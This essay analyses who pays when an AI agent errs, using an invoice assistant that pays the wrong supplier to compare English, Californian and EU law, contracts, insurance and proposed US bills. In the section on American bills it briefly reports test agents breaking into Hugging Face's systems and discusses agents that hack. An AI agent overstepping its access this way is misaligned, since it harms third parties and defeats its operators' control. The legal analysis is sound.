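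English courts can relax the usual test for causation when several careless parties together cause one harm and no single contribution was necessary or sufficient. It may then be enough that each party materially contributed. This rule applies only to parties that breached a duty, so it would not help the victim of the four small changes that together raised the assistant's error rate sixteenfold if each change was reasonable.

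### Invoice 4718 in England and California

The furniture maker's assistant paid €2,600 to Marlow Marine instead of Marlow Timber. Suppose first that the firm and its suppliers are all in England.

Marlow Timber can claim its money without mentioning AI, because it delivered timber under a contract and has not been paid. Paying somebody else does not settle a debt, so the firm still owes €2,600, whether the mistake came from a program or a bookkeeper, and even if nobody could have foreseen it. The same is true in California. In many everyday cases, the deployer pays because it made a promise, and the difficult questions about attribution and negligence do not arise.

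They do come up if Marlow wants compensation for a further loss. Suppose the assistant also emailed Marlow, "Invoice 4718 has been paid." Marlow relied on this and did not arrange an overdraft, so its bank charged it €120 when one of its own payments failed. Marlow could claim the €120 for negligent misstatement, much as Moffatt did.

An English court would probably treat the email as the firm's own statement, because the assistant wrote from the firm's address about the firm's business. Marlow would still have to prove that the firm was careless. Marlow could argue that the harness let the assistant report a payment as complete without comparing the name on the invoice with the name on the account. The firm would reply that the integrator had tested 500 invoices without a wrong payment. If none of those invoices came from a supplier that had changed its name, the test is little help against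 this error.

In California, Marlow would have to prove much the same things. The main arguments open to the furniture maker against the claim for €120 compare as follows:

| The firm's argument | England | California |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant acted on its own | No defence by itself, because software cannot be liable | Section 1714.46 forbids it |
| Nobody could foresee this kind of mistake | Can defeat the claim | Can defeat the claim |
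| Marlow should have checked its bank balance | Can reduce the damages | Can reduce the damages |
| The integrator was at fault | The firm can seek a contribution if the integrator is also liable to Marlow | The firm can present evidence of the integrator's share of the fault |

English and Californian law are closer than they might seem from the new Californian section. The section rules out an argument that would probably have failed in England anyway, and it leaves the most important defences in place.

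Someone less directly affected by the error may get no compensation. Suppose Marlow, short of cash, cancels a delivery, and its haulier loses a day's work worth €400. The haulier has no contract with the furniture maker and suffered no injury or property damage. Courts in both places rarely allow negligence claims for purely financial losses of this kind, even when the defendant was careless.

The furniture maker has paid €5,200 for €2,600 worth of timber, and possibly another €120. It has a right to get the mistaken payment back from Marlow Marine, but the boatyard is bankrupt and will probably return little of it. Whether the firm can recover the rest from its integrator, the model developer or the bank depends largely on the contracts it signed with them.

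## How liability is divided among suppliers

After paying Marlow Timber a second time, the furniture maker will want somebody to share the cost. The model developer trained the model that confused two names, the integrator built the assistant that used it, and the bank sent the money without comparing the names. Each can reply that the others could also have stopped the payment. Economists have a well-known principle for choosing among them, but the law follows it only in part, and contracts often override the result.

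### Who can prevent the loss most cheaply

In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that accident law should minimise the combined cost of accidents and of preventing them. One way is to hold liable the party that can avoid a loss most cheaply. That party will then take every precaution that costs less than the losses it prevents, and skip those that cost more.

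Suppose the furniture maker has grown, and its assistant now has a 2% chance each year of sending €100,000 to the wrong account. The expected loss is €2,000 a year. For €500 a year, the firm could have an employee check large payments, which would cut the chance to 0.5%. For €100, the bank could show the account holder's name and hold the payment until the firm confirms it, which would cut the chance to 0.4%. If each precaution stops the same share of errors whether or not the other is in place, the yearly costs are:

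| Precaution | Cost | Chance of the loss | Expected loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | €0 | 2% | €2,000 | €2,000 |
| The firm's check | €500 | 0.5% | €500 | €1,000 |
| The bank's confirmation | €100 | 0.4% | €400 | €500 |
| Both | €600 | 0.1% | €100 | €700 |

The bank's confirmation alone is the cheapest arrangement. Adding the firm's check would cost another €500 and save only €300. The bank should therefore bear the loss under Calabresi's principle, because it would then spend €100 to save €1,600.

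If the law puts the loss on the firm instead, the firm will pay for its own check unless it can buy the confirmation from the bank. The confirmation is worth up to €600 to the firm and costs the bank €100, so both would gain from a deal. The economist Ronald Coase pointed out in 1960 that if bargaining cost nothing, people would reach the cheapest arrangement wherever the law put the loss. But a furniture maker usually cannot get a bank to redesign its payment service, so it matters where the law puts the loss.

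Scale also affects who the cheapest avoider is. A model that lowered the chance of the loss from 2% to 1.9% would be worth €100 a year to one firm, too little to justify developing it. Across 50,000 similar firms it would be worth €5 million a year, and the model developer could make the improvement once for all of them. Tool providers have the same advantage. When Railway extended its delay on deletions after the PocketOS case, it protected all its customers with one change.

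### Where the principle fails

The calculation assumed that each precaution works by itself. Suppose the bank's confirmation helps only if a clerk reads the name, which takes €50 worth of time a year. Together the two steps cut the chance of the loss to 0.4%, for a total cost of €550, but either step alone does nothing. The clerk has little reason to read the name if the bank bears the whole loss, and the bank has little reason to show the name if the firm bears the whole loss.

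No single party in this case could avoid the loss most cheaply. If the bank pays only when it failed to show the name, and the firm bears the loss otherwise, both have a reason to take precautions. Negligence law works roughly this way, but a court has to know which precautions were reasonable for each party.

Often nobody has that information. When four parties each made a sensible change that doubled the assistant's error rate, the model developer did not know that the bank had stopped checking names, and the bank did not know that the model had become more persistent. None of them would have had the percentages in the table. In 1972 Calabresi and Jon Hirschoff proposed a less demanding test, which puts the loss on the party in the best position to compare the costs of accidents and precautions and to act on the comparison. The court then does not have to make the comparison itself. For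 the invoice assistant, that party might be the integrator, which chooses the model, writes the harness and can test them together.

The integrator must also be able to pay damages. If it has only €20,000 in assets, that is the most it can lose to a €100,000 judgment, and its expected liability is €400 a year. A €500 check would then cost the integrator more than it could save, even though the check would prevent €1,500 of expected losses.

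### The European Union's new product liability rules

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, applies to products that companies put on the market or into service after 9 December 2026. The 1985 directive still covers older products. The new directive takes effect through national laws, which member states had to adopt by the same date.

The EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive treats software as a product, whether it runs on the buyer's device or in the cloud. It excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. Liability is strict, so the injured person must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. In judging this, courts consider the product's ability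 to keep learning, its foreseeable effects on connected products and its cybersecurity.

Under the directive, several companies can be liable for the same defect. The manufacturer of the finished product is liable. The maker of a defective component is also liable if the manufacturer built in or connected the component and it made the product defective. A component can be software or an online service. For an agent, the manufacturer will usually be the integrator, and the component maker will usually be the model developer. The injured person can claim the full amount from either, and the two then settle the shares between themselves. The component maker is not liable if the defect came from the design of the finished product or from the manufacturer's instructions. A deployer is normally not liable, but a company that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control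 is liable as a manufacturer.

Different companies hold different parts of the trace, and the rules on evidence address this problem. Once a claimant has shown that the claim is plausible, a court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, within limits that protect trade secrets. If the defendant does not disclose it, the court presumes that the product was defective. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant only has to show that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely.

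However, the directive covers few of the losses that office agents cause. Only individuals can claim, and only for:

- death or injury, including medically recognised psychological harm
- damage to property, unless they use it exclusively for professional purposes
- destruction or corruption of data that they do not use for professional purposes

The directive does not cover purely financial losses. If a personal assistant deleted a family's photo archive, the family could claim the cost of restoring it. The furniture maker could claim nothing for the €2,600 it sent to Marlow Marine, because it is a company and lost only money. The directive also would not cover a rental business that loses its booking records.

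Manufacturers also keep a defence for defects that nobody could have discovered with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, although member states can restrict it. This defence will be hard to use for well-known problems such as prompt injection.

### Duties under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act aims to prevent harm by giving companies duties that regulators enforce with fines. It does not give injured people a right to compensation. Most of the duties in the supply chain concern high-risk systems. The "provider" of such a system, often the integrator, is whoever develops it, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under their own name.

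Article 26 requires the deployer to assign competent people to oversee the system, follow the provider's instructions, make sure that any input data it controls are relevant, and monitor the system. If the deployer has reason to think the system is creating a serious risk, it must tell the provider and the authorities and stop using the system. It must also keep the logs under its control for at least six months and tell workers before it uses such a system at their workplace.

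Under Article 25, a deployer or another company becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it does any of the following:

- puts its own name or trademark on the system
- substantially modifies it
- changes the purpose of an ordinary AI system so that it becomes high-risk

If the furniture maker started using its invoice assistant to rank job applicants, it would take on the provider's duties. The original provider would then have to cooperate and hand over the necessary information, unless it had clearly ruled out turning its system into a high-risk one. Article 25 also requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with the companies that supply its models, tools and components, specifying the information and technical access the provider needs to comply with the Act. This requirement exempts free and open-source tools but not general-purpose models.

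The Act's bans on certain uses have applied since 2 February 2025, and its duties for developers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2025. Under the 2024 text, most other rules, including Articles 25 and 26, were to apply from 2 August 2026, and those for high-risk AI in products such as machinery and medical devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules to as late as 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI in such products. Whether a company's high-risk duties already apply therefore depends on the amended text rather than the 2024 one.

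The two laws are connected, because a court presumes that a product is defective if it does not meet mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred. But no EU law covers purely financial losses. The Commission proposed a directive on fault-based liability for AI in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025, so each country still applies its own negligence law.

### How contracts move the loss

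For a mistaken payment, the contract with the supplier often matters more than any of these laws. The supplier may use a disclaimer to state that it does not promise a certain result, such as that the assistant will always pay the right firm. A cap limits how much the supplier has to pay if it is liable. An indemnity is a promise to cover somebody else's losses, such as the cost of a claim by an outsider.

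Suppose the furniture maker pays its integrator €200 a month, and the contract caps the integrator's liability at twelve months' fees, or €2,400. If the integrator is entirely at fault for invoice 4718, the furniture maker recovers all but €200 of its loss. If the assistant sends €100,000 to the wrong account, the furniture maker bears €97,600 of the loss.

The cap also weakens the integrator's incentive to be careful. If the chance of the loss is 2% a year, the integrator's expected liability falls from €2,000 a year to €48, so even a €100 precaution is no longer worth paying for. The furniture maker could offer to pay for it, but only if it knows the precaution exists.

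Suppliers have good reasons to cap their liability. An integrator that charges €2,400 a year cannot guarantee every payment its customers might make, and it may not know how large those payments are, whereas the customer knows and can limit them. A cap does more harm when it covers a fault that only the supplier could have found, such as the assistant becoming more likely to confuse similar names after a model update.

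None of these terms bind Marlow Timber, which never agreed to them. If Marlow sued the integrator to recover its €120 bank charge, the integrator could not rely on the cap. But if the furniture maker had promised to indemnify the integrator against claims by outsiders, the furniture maker would have to pay the €120 even if the integrator was at fault.

How often this happens is unclear. The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) claims that developers of the most powerful models use contracts to push responsibility onto smaller companies that cannot test or fix the model. The document summarizes a model law, comes from a group that campaigns on AI risk, and cites no contracts as evidence. Still, large developers have a clear incentive to do this, since they can offer everyone the same terms and small integrators can seldom change them.

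Even so, customers may get some terms that cost the supplier little. Davis Wright Tremaine, an American law firm, advises companies to cover security, logging, notice of incidents and liability in their contracts with agent suppliers. The furniture maker could ask for a higher cap on misdirected payments and for notice whenever the integrator changes the model. It could also ask for traces to be kept for a year, which would help it prove any claim even if the cap stayed the same.

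### What insurance covers

Insurance can pay for the losses that contracts leave with the furniture maker, but the firm has to check that its policies cover them. Verisk, which drafts standard wording for many American insurers, introduced exclusions for generative AI in commercial general liability policies from January 2026. The broadest removes cover for injury, property damage, and harms such as defamation if they arise from generative AI. Insurers choose whether to add these exclusions, so their existence does not show how many businesses have lost cover.

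General liability policies would rarely cover the mistaken transfer, because they mainly cover injury and property damage. The furniture maker would need a policy for crime, cyber incidents or professional errors. Depending on its wording, a policy that covers payments to fraudsters may not cover a payment that the firm's own software sent to the wrong company by mistake.

Insurance can make a firm less careful, because someone else pays for its mistakes, but it can also reward precautions. If premiums matched expected losses, the furniture maker's premium would be €2,000 a year without its €500 check and €500 with it. To offer that discount, the insurer would have to know how much the check reduces the risk, and it has little past data on agents.

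### The American bills

US politicians began to argue more urgently about suppliers' liability after July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The Trump administration prefers lawsuits to new safety rules. *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress that making the creators of AI liable is the best way to guarantee safety. But legal experts doubt that existing law makes them liable, partly because the main federal hacking law requires proof of intent. It is also unclear whether the company that built a model or the business that used it would have to pay.

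Three proposals would settle parts of that question in different ways:

| Proposal | Who would be liable | On what basis | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act | Mainly developers, and deployers that misuse or substantially modify a system | Product liability | Introduced in the Senate on 29 September 2025 and sent to the Judiciary Committee |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Developers and operators of agents that hack | Lack of reasonable safeguards, or reckless use | Announced on 1 October 2026 |
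| CLAIM Act | Developers | Harm by their agents, even if the developer took reasonable care | Discussion draft, released on 7 October 2026 |

A bill that has not become law when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

The AI LEAD Act, from Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, would apply product liability to almost any software that helps make decisions. According to National Law Review's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025), a claimant could sue a developer for defective design, failure to warn, or breach of express warranty, or under strict liability. A claimant alleging defective design would have to prove that a reasonable alternative was feasible. Developers could not use their terms to waive users' rights or unreasonably limit their own liability.

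A deployer would be liable if it substantially changed the system without the developer's permission or intentionally misused it. Otherwise it could ask the court to dismiss the case against it, as long as the developer was solvent and subject to the court's jurisdiction. This would shift the loss towards the developer, which has more money and more control over the model. But it would give the furniture maker less reason to limit the assistant's access to its bank account, unless courts treated granting access carelessly as a separate ground for liability.

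Courts may do some of this without the bill. UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* describes *Garcia v. Character.AI*, a case about a teenager's suicide, in which a court accepted that a chatbot app could be a product and let a claim against its developer proceed. The claim concerned defects in the app's design, not the ideas it expressed.

The AI Agent Accountability Act, by Hawley and the Democratic senator Chris Murphy, deals only with hacking. Two days before he and Murphy announced the bill, Hawley outlined a planned bill that would make companies liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment, as Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports. The standard for developers may be closer to ordinary negligence. According to a Taiwanese news report, *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), a developer would be liable if it knew or should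 have known that its agent could hack and did not put reasonable safeguards in place. Both developers and operators could face criminal as well as civil liability. It is unclear whether the bill has been introduced. Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, describes it as introduced, but Hawley's own news release, which Targeted News Service carried, only announces it.

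Representative Lori Trahan's draft Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act goes further, because a developer could be liable even after taking reasonable care. It would also make it easier for outsiders to sue, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026). If the act covered purely financial losses, Marlow Timber could claim its €120 from the model developer without proving that anyone had been careless.

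Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act, introduced on 21 July 2026, covers agents that shop and manage accounts for consumers. It would require their suppliers to follow users' instructions and act with the care of an ordinarily prudent person. But the bill does not settle who pays if an agent misunderstands a request. Davis Wright Tremaine gives the example of a user who asks for "a good hotel in New York" and gets a much more expensive booking than expected.

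### The case for making developers strictly liable

Under negligence law, a developer that takes reasonable care pays nothing for the harm its product still causes. In the table, the bank's confirmation leaves an expected loss of €400 a year, and any further precaution would cost more than it saves. Strict liability would shift that €400 from whoever suffers the loss to the supplier. In *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, Donald Hawthorne, a lawyer at Carter Ledyard, asks whether negligence is an adequate framework if reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk to outsiders.

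Strict liability would also affect how widely companies use agents. If the developer has to pay the €400 in accident costs, it will raise the price by about that much. A firm that gains only €300 a year from the assistant will then stop using it. This is the right result because the assistant costs more in accidents than it earns. Under negligence, the firm might keep using it at other people's expense.

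Another argument for strict liability is that carelessness can be hard to prove. Marlow Timber cannot inspect how the developer trained or tested the model, so it may fail to prove that the developer was careless even if it was. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate hearing on 30 September 2026 that existing state law is flexible enough to deal with AI in civil courts, but he urged Congress to make developers strictly liable. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, is more doubtful about existing law. Stanciuc reports that he warned that agents could do things that would be crimes if a person did them, and that no one might be liable. In *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short* (2026), Weil proposes changes to make AI companies answer for what their systems do.

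The argument for holding the model developer strictly liable is weaker when a mistake depends on how the deployer set up the agent. For example, if a deployer connects an agent to a bank account and lets it pay €100,000 without approval, the developer may not know. If the developer pays for every loss, careful deployers will subsidise careless ones through the price of the model. Courts could reduce the developer's share when the deployer was at fault, but they would then have to investigate whether the deployer was careless, which would make strict liability less simple to apply.

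High liability can also discourage useful systems. Herbosch argues that AI mostly resembles traditional products and needs special treatment mainly when a system is highly complex or when many of its benefits go to others. If a fraud-detection agent protects thousands of people who don't pay for it, the developer bears the cost of its mistakes but earns only part of its value. The developer might then withdraw the agent even though it does more good than harm.

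Herbosch also suggests the smaller change of treating inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect. Under American law, manufacturers are strictly liable for such defects, whereas a design defect claim usually requires proof of a better alternative. A developer would then be strictly liable for some of its model's failures without having to pay for every harm. But adequate data is hard to define for a model that customers can use for almost anything.

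The Future of Life Institute's model law would make a developer strictly liable only if a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations caused a catastrophe, defined as at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, $1 billion in property damage or a significant disruption of critical infrastructure. Deployers and integrators would be exempt, and the law would void contracts requiring them to indemnify the developer. Like California's section 1714.46, it would bar the defence that the AI acted on its own. The argument for developer liability is strongest in these cases because no integrator could pay for such a disaster and its victims would have had no chance to protect themselves. For a misdirected payment, however, exempting the deployer would excuse the party that can most easily limit the damage.

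### The case for negligence

Negligence liability can give several parties a reason to be careful, because each has to pay if it neglects its own part. This suits agents, whose failures often involve a model, a harness, a tool and somebody's decision about access. English law relies mainly on negligence for such cases, as the UKJT statement explains. Senate negotiators considered a similar approach in a September 2026 draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

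Under a formula the American judge Learned Hand gave in 1947, a party is negligent if it omits a precaution that costs less than the expected loss it would prevent. By this test the bank is negligent if it doesn't ask for confirmation, because spending €100 would have prevented €1,600 of losses. If the bank doesn't ask, the firm is also negligent if it omits its €500 check, which would prevent €1,500. If the bank does ask, the check would prevent only €300, so the firm can reasonably omit it.

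What the law requires of one party can depend on what another party does. A court can work out afterwards from the records what each party should have done, but a firm whose agent makes payments has to choose its precautions beforehand, perhaps without knowing what the bank checks. Technical standards could help by specifying, for example, that a payment service must show the account holder's name to the owner of any agent.

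Lawsuits also cost money, so a customer who loses €2,600 is unlikely to hire experts to reconstruct the run unless the same fault has affected many customers. A negligence rule may therefore do little to deter suppliers from being careless when losses are small.

### The case for making deployers pay

Deployers decide what an agent can access, and they know how much money is at stake. Outsiders also know who the deployer is. Marlow Timber has a contract with the furniture maker that deployed the agent, but may never have heard of the integrator or the model developer.

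A rule can make the deployer compensate outsiders and still let it recover some of the money from its suppliers. The furniture maker could pay Marlow and then recover a share from the integrator, just as a manufacturer can recover from a component maker under the EU directive. The two companies, which have the logs, would then argue about fault between themselves, and Marlow would not have to wait for the outcome.

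This works only if the deployer can recover the money. With a cap of €2,400, a supplier that caused a €100,000 loss would avoid paying nearly all of it, and the deployer might go bankrupt before it could compensate anyone else. Small deployers also cannot test a model as thoroughly as its developer can, so they would be paying for hidden defects they can do little about.

For routine business losses, it still seems best to start by making the deployer compensate outsiders, provided that the deployer can then recover the money from a careless supplier. Deployers control the system's access and can usually absorb losses of a few thousand euros. Strict liability for developers is easier to justify as the possible harm grows beyond what a deployer could pay for or prevent. Between those extremes, a lawmaker could let suppliers cap their liability for ordinary mistakes, but not for faults they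 knew about and hid from customers.
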